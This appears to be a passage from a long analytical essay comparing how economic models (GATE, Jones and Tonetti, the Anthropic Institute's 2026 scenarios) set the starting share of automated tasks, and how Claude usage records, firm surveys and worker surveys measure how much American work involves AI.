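Epoch AI warns that GATE's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones. About a year after the model's release, an Epoch AI researcher wrote in *How close is AI to taking my job* that it has over forty parameters and a "clunky" solution method. In Epoch AI's experience, the parameters that matter most are the training requirement for full automation, the compute gap fraction, and the returns to research on hardware and software. The starting share is not on that list. The documentation still describes a full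 sensitivity analysis as future work.

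## Jones and Tonetti: counting all past automation

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, count automation by any machine, not just AI, so their share is far higher than the starting shares of Davidson and Epoch AI. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of the tasks in American private business in 2023. They work out how much of past growth came from automation and use the answer to simulate the coming decades.

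The January 2026 version has the same automated shares but different growth results, mainly because Jones and Tonetti then set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. They have since lowered it to 0.3 and cite the same survey of published estimates to support both values.

### ChatGPT as historian

To find out which tasks machines have taken over, Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but decided to use Deep Research, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT that looks up sources and writes reports. They first asked it to list 100 to 150 tasks that are essential to an industry. People must be able to do each task in principle, and the industry must have needed it in 1950 as well as today. Painting the outside of a car qualifies, although machines now do all of it.

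They then ask ChatGPT to rate each task at ten-year intervals as automated, not automated, or automated to some percentage. The automated share for a year is the unweighted average of these ratings across all tasks. Jones and Tonetti don't weight tasks by importance because their model already includes a task's importance in the productivity of the people or machines that do it. As in GATE, a task automated long ago therefore counts as much as any other.

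Across private business, the automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share varies widely between industries. In recent years, machines did about half of the tasks in retail trade and more than 85 percent of those in computer and electronics manufacturing.

The growth results depend on the automation rate, which is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It has averaged 1.7 percent in private business since 1950, with little change over time. At that rate, the share of tasks that people do halves about every 41 years.

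| Sector | Period | Automation rate per year | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 12.8% |

Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that this evidence is weak. In a disclaimer at the front of the January version, they call the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results, and in the March version they call it a "heroic measurement". They intend to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times, which would at least show how much the answers vary. They also mention Google's Gemini as a check in *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the slides for a January talk.

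Repeating the questions would not correct errors in them. The published prompt for motor vehicles asks ChatGPT what fraction of farms have automated each task, evidently left over from the prompt for agriculture. The rule that every task must have existed in 1950 may also raise the estimated automated share. Work such as repairing computers did not exist then, and Jones and Tonetti treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks. If people do most of this newer work, a list of old tasks makes the economy look more automated than it is.

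### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti try to explain total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in the quantities of capital and labour does not account for. In their model, the switch from a worker to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches at the point where both cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. Productivity growth is then

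$$g_{TFP} = b + s_K\,(g_K - g_L)$$

Here *g*<sub>K</sub> is the rate at which machines get better at their tasks, *g*<sub>L</sub> is the rate at which people get better at theirs, and *s*<sub>K</sub> is capital's share of income. The baseline *b* combines people's own improvement with every other source of productivity growth. For private business, Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline is −0.1 percent a year and that machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With an average capital share of 35 percent, these estimates give the observed productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year, nearly all of it from better machines.

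The ChatGPT figures enter the calculation through the baseline. When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the ones that remain, which makes labour as a whole more effective even if nobody gets better at any single task. At an automation rate of 1.7 percent and an elasticity of 0.3, this concentration raises labour's effectiveness by about 2.4 percent a year. Its measured effectiveness grew by 2.3 percent a year, which leaves no growth to attribute to the baseline.

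The calculation also assumes that newly automated tasks take at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as complex mathematics, tend to be easy for machines. Because the assumption only sets a minimum, the estimated gap between machines and people is a lower bound.

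They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had never taken over another task. With an elasticity below one, spending on the tasks machines already did would have shrunk as those tasks became cheaper. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42 percent, and further improvements in machines would have mattered less and less. According to the March version, at least 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

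The January version put the loss at 134 percent of growth. It exceeds 100 percent because, in that version, productivity would have fallen by 0.9 percent a year without further automation. The versions differ because they use different elasticities. The March version gives 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 and still gives 134 percent at 0.5.

The results for single industries are lower, partly because Jones and Tonetti freeze automation in 1987 for most of them, which leaves less time for losses to build up. The loss is 57 percent of productivity growth in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail trade and 20 percent in computers. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, gives an estimate of "around half", which is closer to these industry results than to the one for private business.

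The finding that automation caused most productivity growth in American private business holds only if ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is roughly right. If the true rate were half that estimate, the baseline would rise to 1.1 percent a year and account for almost all productivity growth. The estimated gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case.

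The accounting also cannot confirm the 81 percent level, because it uses only the automation rate. If people had done half as many tasks at every date as ChatGPT estimated, the automated share in 2023 would have been about 90 percent, but the automation rate would have been the same.

### Why growth accelerates slowly from such a high share

In the model, the tasks that people still do hold back output, even though 81 percent of tasks are already automated. The 19 percent of tasks that people did in 2023 accounted for 58 percent of all income, because people are scarce and improve slowly. By the formula in the March version, output would rise by only about 26 percent if all existing machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do.

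Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to AI. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, and unlimited productivity in the tasks it performs would raise output by less than 1 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. If AI did all cognitive tasks with unlimited productivity, and these tasks made up a third of output, output would rise by about 18 percent, or by 50 percent at the January elasticity. These are one-time gains, and the estimates exclude any effect on research.

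In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, which speeds up automation. The extra output then funds more research. In the January version, which starts in 2020, output per person is 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. The March version lowers the 2060 figure to 13 percent. The slides for a talk in May give 4 percent for 2040 and 15 percent for 2060.

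The trend already includes a lot of automation because it projects past growth forward, and by Jones and Tonetti's accounting, that growth came mostly from machines taking over tasks. The 4 percent therefore measures only the effect of automation speeding up.

They also vary how automation ends. Machines may eventually do everything, people may keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are practically identical for the first 75 years. What governs the speed is a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself, Φ (phi), which the March version approximates as

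$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_L + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

Here *x* is the automation rate at the start, σ is the elasticity of substitution and *g*<sub>Y</sub> is the initial growth of total output, about 3 percent a year. If Φ is above one, growth eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year. With an automation rate of 1.7 percent, Φ is then close to one, and growth rises so slowly that it reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. The starting share does not appear in the formula.

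A second simulation in the March version shows that the automated share determines little about future growth. It uses the same shares but assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points faster than people, which makes Φ about two. Growth exceeds 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti also tried a single 25 percent increase in research productivity, which raised the gain over trend after twenty years from 4 percent to 22 percent.

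In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) still expects delay, because growth can accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do.

The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity will stop mattering once people are no longer the weak links, so the main disagreement is over how soon general-purpose robots will arrive. He expects them around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The fastest scenario in Jones's May slides has growth of 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) also gives the model's elasticity as 0.2, so Jones and Tonetti may have revised it again since March.

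His forecast for robots goes far beyond his evidence, which is mainly AI's progress on cognitive benchmarks. His objection to the data is stronger. The data series that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, so they would hardly show any speedup in automation from recent AI.

### What the 81 percent can tell a modeller about AI

The 81 percent figure is almost no guide to how much work AI has automated, because Jones and Tonetti do not separate AI from other machines and nearly all of the increase since 1950 came before large language models. If their count were used as an AI capability curve, AI would have passed 20 percent before 1950, when no computer could have done a fifth of cognitive work.

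The two kinds of share have different denominators. If AI had automated 10 percent of the tasks that people did in 2023, that would be 1.9 percent of all the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list, and would raise their automated share from 81 to about 83 percent. This conversion is rough because their count gives tasks equal weight, while Davidson weights them by earnings. The conversion also leaves out cases where AI replaces an older machine, which would not change their count.

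Their data can still help check other models. They report that computers earned about 3 percent of income in American private business in recent years, down from 4.3 percent around 2000. The fall fits an elasticity below one, since computers became vastly cheaper over the same period. But 3 percent is about thirty times the share of world output from which Epoch AI inferred GATE's starting value of 10 percent of tasks automated. Using 3 percent in GATE's formula, with the cost ratio from the earlier example, would imply that computers had already automated about three quarters of tasks. The two shares cover different economies and different kinds of spending, so three quarters is no better an estimate than 10 percent, but the difference shows how much GATE's figure depends on which spending counts as computing.

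The automation rate is more useful to a modeller than the share, because it shows how fast automation proceeded before modern AI. At 1.7 percent a year, machines would need about 13 years to take over a fifth of the tasks that people still do. In Davidson's best-guess run, AI goes from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them in five years. At the earlier rate, machines would take over about 8 percent of the remaining tasks in that time.

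## The Anthropic Institute's scenarios: a start from usage in 2026

Charles Jones also co-wrote a model that counts only the work of AI and takes its starting share from data on how people use AI. The Anthropic Institute published the model in September 2026 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anton Korinek, Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Korinek and colleagues start from figures that imply a performed share of 1.4 percent in mid-2026, then follow three assumed paths to the start of 2030. AI performs 20 percent of all tasks by spring 2029 on the most extreme path, but does not reach that share by 2030 on the other two.

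Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, and one of the two starting figures comes from records of how people use its product, Claude. McCrory works for Anthropic and co-wrote the study that produced the figure. The authors say the views in the paper are their own. The starting share of 1.4 percent is far below the one in GATE, even though an AI developer might want AI to look important.

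### Two figures and their product

The affected share at the start is 14 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts*, calculated it from Claude usage data as the average share of an occupation's tasks on which people use Claude at work. The diffusion share is 10 percent, a round figure that Korinek and colleagues chose after looking at a Census Bureau survey of firms. The performed share is the product:

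$$\underbrace{0.14}_{\text{affected share}}\times\underbrace{0.10}_{\text{diffusion share}}=\underbrace{0.014}_{\text{performed share}}$$

AI therefore takes part in about one of every 70 task instances in the American economy. The model assumes that all of this AI use is in cognitive occupations, where AI takes part in 2.2 percent of task instances.

The automation share, the fraction of these instances that AI does alone rather than with a worker, is 0.5 in the modest scenario, 0.75 in the substantial one and 0.9 in the extreme one. AI therefore automates between 0.7 and 1.3 percent of all task instances.

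Each scenario keeps its automation share constant from the start, so the scenarios disagree about the present as well as the future. The lower values probably describe 2026 better. According to Korinek and colleagues, about half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation, as does about three quarters of the use through the interface that connects Claude to other software. They intend 0.9 for a world where people routinely hand whole jobs to AI agents. Even 0.5 may be too high for AI in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 66 percent of users rely on AI only to augment tasks.

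The calculation also discounts assistance twice. Massenkoff and McCrory give half weight to use in which Claude only assists, so the 14 percent is already reduced for assistance. If Claude only assists in half of the affected tasks, counting those tasks in full would raise the affected share to about 19 percent. The performed share would then be 1.9 percent, and AI would automate 0.9 percent of instances outright.

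Weighting by pay would also raise the affected share. The 14 percent is an average weighted by employment, while the model is supposed to weight tasks by wages, and the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more than workers with no exposure. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities found in many occupations, which could make AI's reach look wider than it is.

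With so small a performed share, AI has almost no effect on today's output. Korinek and colleagues approximate the gain in total factor productivity as

$$\Delta\ln \mathrm{TFP}\approx s_L\,m\,d\,a$$

Here *m* is the affected share, *d* is the diffusion share and *s*<sub>L</sub> is labour's share of income, which the scenarios set at 60 percent. The last term, *a*, is the log productivity gain on each instance done with AI. It starts at between 0.30 and 0.45, which means AI makes an instance 35 to 57 percent more productive. The formula then puts productivity in mid-2026 only about 0.25 to 0.4 percent above what it would have been without AI.

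### Can a share of firms stand for a share of instances?

The diffusion share is hard to measure because the Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, while the model's input is how often they use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 percent.

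Korinek and colleagues argue that these figures overstate the share of task instances done with AI, because firms that adopt AI use it on few tasks and only some of the time. The Census data support this argument, since 57 percent of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. If firms with 32 percent of workers used AI in three of every ten instances of the affected tasks, the diffusion share would be about 10 percent. Korinek and colleagues do not make this calculation, and three in ten is a guess.

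Firm data can also understate diffusion. A simple count gives a shop with five employees the same weight as a large bank, although large firms use AI more. It can miss people who use AI at work when their employer has not formally adopted it. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23 percent of firms, or 41 percent when weighted by employment. The count also includes firms with hardly any affected tasks, whereas the diffusion share covers only tasks on which people already use AI.

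Surveys of workers come closer to measuring what the model needs. Bick and colleagues show each respondent the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ask which they do regularly and which they use generative AI for. They find that in 40 percent of job tasks, at least one in five workers uses AI, though usually fewer than half do. These shares still overstate diffusion, since a worker who uses AI for a task may not use it every time. If such workers use it half the time, the diffusion share for these tasks is at least 10 percent and usually below 25 percent.

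On that assumption, 10 percent is a low but possible diffusion share. The affected share looks more doubtful, because these tasks make up 40 percent of the total, not 14 percent. If all tasks have equal weight, the survey figures together imply that AI takes part in at least 4 percent of task instances.

Data on working hours give a similar result. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that workers spent 5.2 percent of all American working hours using AI in early 2026, according to the trade publication TechInformed. That is nearly four times the performed share of 1.4 percent, although the two measure different things. The hours figure could be too high, because someone may report an hour of AI use in which AI did only a few minutes' work. It could also be too low, because AI shortens the tasks it helps with, and tasks it does alone take up hardly any working time.

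Korinek and colleagues are probably right that a share of firms overstates the share of instances. But they seem to have corrected too far or started from too low an affected share. If any AI assistance counts, a performed share of 4 or 5 percent fits the worker surveys better than 1.4 percent does. The surveys provide much less evidence about how much work AI automates outright.

### The curves from 2026 to 2030

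Both shares follow logistic curves, which are S-shaped. They rise slowly at first, fastest at half of their ceiling, and slowly again as they approach it:

$$m_t=\frac{0.624}{1+e^{-\kappa_m(t-t_m)}}\qquad\qquad d_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa_d(t-t_d)}}$$

The κ (kappa) terms set how fast each curve rises, and *t*<sub>m</sub> and *t*<sub>d</sub> are the dates when the curves reach half their ceilings. The affected share cannot exceed 62.4 percent, the share of workers in cognitive occupations, because Korinek and colleagues leave out robots and physical tasks. The diffusion share can reach 100 percent.

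Two points determine each curve, the starting value in mid-2026 and an assumed value for the start of 2030, three and a half years later. For the affected share, the speed is

$$\kappa_m=\frac{1}{3.5}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{0.624-0.14}{0.14}\cdot\frac{m_{2030}}{0.624-m_{2030}}\right]$$

In the extreme scenario this gives 0.75, so the ratio of affected cognitive tasks to unaffected ones roughly doubles every year. The corresponding ratio for diffusion grows about as fast. In the modest scenario, the two ratios grow by 15 and 26 percent a year.

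| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Performed share, all tasks | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Performed share, cognitive tasks | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Automated outright, all tasks | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth of output over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

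The affected share of tasks is easy to confuse with the performed share. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that in the modest scenario people use AI for 4 percent of tasks by 2030. This is a performed share, nearly triple the 1.4 percent in 2026, but it looks like a decline if compared with the affected share of 14 percent in 2026. Korinek and colleagues add to the confusion by describing the performed share in 2030 as the tasks that AI has "impacted".

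Unlike Davidson's model and GATE, this model has no link to computing power. It takes a chosen path of automation and calculates the effects on output, wages and employment. A higher starting share therefore has no effect on investment in better AI.

### When AI performs 20 percent of tasks

The dates and yearly figures below are calculated from Korinek and colleagues' formulas and starting values. They give no date themselves for a performed share of 20 percent.

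| Performed share, all tasks | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

In the extreme scenario, the performed share reaches 20 percent of all tasks around the end of March 2029. By then AI affects about 43 percent of tasks and takes part in about 46 percent of the instances of each affected task (0.43 × 0.46 ≈ 0.20). For cognitive tasks alone, the requirement is about 12.5 percent of all tasks. AI reaches that level around early August 2028, when it affects 36 percent of tasks and takes part in 34 percent of the instances of each.

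Counting only the instances that AI does alone delays these dates slightly. AI automates 20 percent of cognitive tasks outright in September 2028 and 20 percent of all tasks in June 2029. The delay is short because nine tenths of AI use in this scenario is automation.

The substantial scenario reaches 19.2 percent of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030, just short of 20 percent. If its curves continued, it would reach 20 percent about a month later, and 20 percent of all tasks in March 2031. By the same extrapolation, the modest scenario would reach these two levels in 2034 and 2037. Those dates have little value, since Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they expect robots to matter after that.

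Davidson's 20 percent milestone depends on what AI could readily automate, so none of these dates is an estimate of when AI will reach it. If firms adopt AI slowly, AI could reach the milestone long before it performs a fifth of cognitive work. Even so, in the extreme scenario AI performs a fifth of cognitive work in 2028, about a decade before it is able to automate that share in Davidson's best-guess run. The affected share, already 22 percent of cognitive tasks at the start, doesn't measure his milestone either, because it includes tasks on which AI only helps.

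For the next year or so, it will be hard to tell from the performed share which path the economy is on. At the start of 2027, the extreme and modest scenarios differ by only one percentage point, much less than the gap between the model's 1.4 percent and the 5.2 percent of working hours. Because a change of method could easily hide a difference that small, researchers will have to repeat the same survey and track how fast the share grows.

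### Where the 2030 values come from

The 2030 values are assumptions. Korinek and colleagues call the scenarios illustrative and attach no probabilities to them. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), Anthropic does not say which is more likely. The dates in 2028 and 2029 depend on the extreme scenario's assumed values of 50 and 60 percent for 2030, so they are not evidence that AI will reach 20 percent by then.

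The affected shares of 20, 30 and 50 percent span a range of published ratings from early 2023 of which tasks a language model could speed up. The diffusion shares have less support. Korinek and colleagues note only that people have taken up language models quickly, while earlier technologies spread much more slowly.

Because of the ratings, the affected share starts as a measure of use and ends as a measure of feasibility, so part of its rise from 14 to 50 percent is a change of definition. Massenkoff and McCrory find that actual use covers only a fraction of the tasks AI could in theory speed up, so a measure of feasibility would have started well above 14 percent. If it had started at 30 percent, a diffusion share of about 5 percent would give the same performed share of 1.4 percent. Today's output depends only on the product of the two shares, so it would be the same, but both curves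 would have different shapes.

*What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's website accompanying the model, says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, along with rapid adoption. The model doesn't simulate this self-improvement. Research in the model raises labour productivity but doesn't automate any work, and any gains from self-improving AI enter through the assumptions.

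The only actual expectations come from a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Its median answers imply that by 2030 AI will be able to do tasks making up 44 percent of the economy and that people will use it for 40 percent of that work. The product is a performed share of about 18 percent, well above the 12 percent in the substantial scenario. On the same logistic curves, AI would perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks around May 2029 and 20 percent of all tasks around April 2030. The survey is weak evidence about the future because most respondents are not experts and their answers vary widely. The middle half of the answers about use ranges from 22 to 61 percent.

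Anthropic reports that some economists who read an early draft considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The worker surveys support the second objection. If AI already takes part in about 5 percent of work, it has passed the 4 percent the modest scenario assumes for 2030.

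## What usage data show

Estimates of how much American work already involves AI range from the Anthropic Institute's 1.4 percent of task instances to the 4 or 5 percent that fits surveys of workers. Both are based on what people do with AI, but they differ mainly because researchers measure this in different units, such as conversations, firms, workers' tasks and working hours, and have to make different assumptions to convert each unit into a share of work.

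### Matching conversations to tasks

Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, observed exposure, starts from O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. Anthropic has Claude read anonymised conversations and match them to these tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory use conversations from August and November 2025. Where several tasks mean nearly the same thing, they divide the conversations among those tasks.

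A task counts as covered if it passes two tests. Published ratings from 2023 must list it as something a language model could help people do at least twice as fast, and work-related Claude use must exceed a minimum. The score of an occupation *o* is then

$$E_o=\sum_t \tau_{o,t}\,c_t\,h_t$$

Here τ (tau) is the fraction of working time that the occupation spends on task *t*, and *c* is one for a covered task and zero otherwise. The weight *h* is one if Claude carries out the task and one half if it only assists. If an occupation spends 20 percent of its time on tasks that Claude carries out and another 20 percent on tasks where it assists, its score is 30 percent. The average score over all workers is the 14 percent that the Anthropic Institute uses as its affected share.

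Massenkoff and McCrory give assistance half weight because they want to measure the risk that AI displaces workers, and they expect delegation to matter more for jobs. They list the size of this discount and the minimum level of use among their judgment calls, and report that other choices barely change the ranking of occupations. But a growth model depends on the scores themselves, which could all double without changing the ranking. Without the discount, the 14 percent would stay the same if Claude carried out every covered task, and would rise to 28 percent if Claude only assisted.

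Scores vary widely by occupation. Computer programmers score 75 percent and data entry keyers 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, and the rest average about 20 percent. An occupation scores zero when its tasks appear too rarely in Claude's records, so some of its workers may still use AI. Cooks and dishwashers score zero, for example, but Bick and colleagues find that 11 percent of fast food and counter workers use generative AI on the job.

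Conversation records cannot give a performed share by themselves. Bick and colleagues write the number of conversations about a task as a product:

$$C_t=\omega_t\,a_t\,n_t$$

In this formula, ω is the task's share of all work, *a* is the fraction of workers doing the task who use AI, and *n* is the number of conversations that one instance of the task takes. Many conversations about debugging could mean that most programmers use AI, or that each bug takes ten conversations. The records also contain nothing about people who don't use Claude. The diffusion share therefore has to come from another source. With the Institute's value of 10 percent, an affected share of 14 to 28 percent gives a performed share of 1.4 to 2.8 percent.

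### A quarter of the tasks in half of all jobs

Anthropic publishes its usage data in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) covers conversations from November 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), that edition shows AI being used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs, up from 36 percent in early 2025.

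This is easy to misread as a statement about half of all work. If "jobs" means occupations, and all occupations are the same size, the figure allows a wide range of affected shares. At the low end, half of the occupations have AI in exactly a quarter of their tasks and the others have none. At the high end, half have it in all their tasks and the others in just under a quarter:

$$0.49\times0.25\approx 0.12\;\le\;\text{affected share}\;\le\;0.49\times1+0.51\times0.25\approx 0.62$$

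If we guess that people use AI on an average of 40 percent of tasks in the first group and 10 percent in the second, the affected share is about 25 percent. A diffusion share of 10 percent would then give a performed share of 2.5 percent.

The January report also divides conversations into automation, where the user hands over a whole task such as a translation, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on something together. Axios describes the split as about even, with slightly more augmentation. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more.

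The split is based on conversations, so it is weak evidence of how much labour AI replaces. Someone who delegates a translation to AI still has to write the request, check the result and correct it. The split also depends on which customers and products the sample includes, and businesses could run thousands of short automated requests in the time one person spends on a long conversation.

### Asking firms

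In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks a large rotating sample of employers about AI. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. Since then, it has asked about AI use in any business function. Firms that use AI only for marketing or bookkeeping now count, so any rise across that date is partly due to the change in wording.

The employment-weighted figure of 32 percent that Korinek and colleagues cite comes from the wider question. To convert it into a share of work, suppose that a typical adopter has ten functions of equal size, uses AI in three, and does a quarter of the work in those three with AI. The performed share is then

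$$0.32\times0.3\times0.25=0.024$$

or 2.4 percent. Starting from the 41 percent of workers whose firms have staff using AI in their own tasks would give 3.1 percent. Only the first number in each calculation is a measurement.

Other business surveys find far more adoption. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that 88 percent of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025 and 70 percent used generative AI in at least one function. But adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out work in many steps, was in single-digit percentages in nearly all functions. An organisation can therefore count as an adopter while AI does very little of its work.

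The Census Bureau probably also misses use that managers don't know about. Bick and colleagues find that 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. A few months earlier, only 41 percent of workers were at firms that reported any such use by staff, so even if all of them used AI, the share would be below 45 percent. Growth in use between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but workers at these firms probably don't all use AI.

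### Asking workers about tasks and hours

Bick and colleagues ran four rounds of an online survey between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. On average, workers regularly do 4.7 of the ten tasks the survey shows them. The unit of analysis is one worker paired with one task.

The published results group tasks by the percentage of their workers who use AI, in bands of ten points. Taking the midpoint of each band, and weighting it by the band's share of all pairs, gives the average:

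$$\begin{aligned}&0.257(5)+0.312(15)+0.216(25)+0.105(35)\\&\quad+0.081(45)+0.027(55)+0.001(65)\approx 20\end{aligned}$$

Workers therefore use AI in about 20 percent of the pairs. Since fewer than half of workers use AI at all, those who do must use it for about two of their tasks.

The next step is to estimate how often they use it, starting from the St. Louis economists' figure of 5.2 percent of working hours. If people divide their time evenly among their tasks, AI is in use for about a quarter of the time that they spend on the tasks they use it for:

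$$\frac{0.052}{0.20}=0.26$$

The previous section's guess that such workers use AI half the time implies that workers overall use it for 10 percent of their working hours, about twice the share they report.

These figures also show that the affected share depends strongly on which tasks count as affected. The table applies the 26 percent to tasks above different cutoffs.

| A task counts as affected if at least this share of its workers use AI | Affected share | Diffusion share | Performed share from these tasks |
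|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 43% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| 30% | 21% | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 3% | 14.4% | 0.4% |

The diffusion share stays fairly close to the Institute's 10 percent, but the affected share ranges from 3 to 74 percent. Most of the difference between the Institute's figures and the worker surveys therefore comes from which tasks are counted as affected. To get an affected share of 14 percent, a task must count as affected only if nearly 40 percent of workers use AI for it. A model with a cutoff that strict also has to account for AI use on tasks below the cutoff, and the Institute's model leaves that use out.

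The hours figure leaves out the time that AI saves. Under the productivity gains that Korinek and colleagues assume, the work that people do with AI in 5.2 of every 100 hours worked would have taken 7.0 to 8.2 hours without it, a saving of 1.8 to 3.0 hours. The performed share rises to 7 to 8 percent when tasks are measured by the time they took before AI.

This calculation assumes that people would have done the same work without AI, and that an hour of reported use is a full hour of AI-assisted work. Bick and colleagues also ask users how much time AI saves them, but to answer, users must estimate how long the work would have taken without it, and their estimates may be poor.

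Bick and colleagues find that average hours per user have been flat since late 2024, so the growth in total hours has come mostly from new users. They also find that people with at least six months' experience use AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. The number of users and tasks per user could therefore both keep growing even if AI does not improve.

### Biases in the data

Claude's users differ from typical workers, and much of what they do is coding. Bick and colleagues sort AI use into 332 types of work and compare their survey with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Designing computer systems and applications accounts for 16.7 percent of use in the Claude data but 2.0 percent in the survey. Claude's figures have a correlation of 0.34 with the survey's and only 0.08 with Copilot's. Researchers who built observed exposure from another company's records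 would probably find different tasks covered.

Some of this disagreement comes from the bias towards generic tasks mentioned earlier, which arises because a matching program usually has no information about the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help with data analysis, the program may assign the conversation to occupations that list data analysis as a separate task. About 15 percent of the ChatGPT messages fall under editing written material, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task.

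Counting conversations under the wrong task could raise or lower the affected share. A generic task can pass the minimum in occupations where few people use AI for it, because conversations about other tasks are counted towards it. Tasks described by their purpose have the opposite problem, since some of their conversations are counted elsewhere. For example, directing an organisation's operations accounts for 4.1 percent of AI use in the survey but 0.2 percent in the Claude data.

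If a task counts as covered once its use reaches a minimum, every hour that workers spend on it counts towards the affected share, even if only a few of them use AI. If that minimum is fixed, the share can also rise just because Claude gains customers. So the share could be high while most people still do most of their work without AI.

Surveys avoid some of these problems but may overstate AI use. Bick and colleagues' respondents belong to a paid online panel, whose members may use AI more than other people do. Bick and colleagues weight their sample to match official employment statistics, and their figures for ChatGPT use agree with those from a survey that recruited people by postal address. Still, Stanford HAI puts adoption of generative AI in the United States at 28.3 percent of the population, whereas 62 percent of the adults in Bick and colleagues' survey use it at work or elsewhere.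 The populations and methods differ, but if the lower figure were nearer the truth for workers too, the shares calculated above would fall by about half.

Unrecorded use, by contrast, makes estimates too low. Bick and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because people may not notice when other software uses AI, for example to suggest wording as they type. Surveys of hours also leave out AI that runs unattended, such as software that sorts incoming invoices overnight.

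Other use may save no labour. A lawyer might ask AI for a second opinion on a finished memo, or have it draft five versions of a letter when one would have done. Both count as AI taking part in a task, but neither replaces any of the lawyer's time. Employment data are consistent with modest labour savings. Massenkoff and McCrory find no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI, and estimate that their method would detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. This is weak evidence that savings are modest, because firms may keep workers after AI has taken over some of their tasks.

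AI also does work that is on no list of occupational tasks. For example, a company might have it summarise every customer call when nobody wrote such summaries before. A program that matches AI usage to listed tasks has to assign this work to the nearest task or leave it out, and a survey with a fixed list of tasks will usually miss it. A starting share should exclude it because the models weight tasks by what people earned from or spent on them in a base year, when this task had no weight. As a result, the performed share understates what AI contributes to output.

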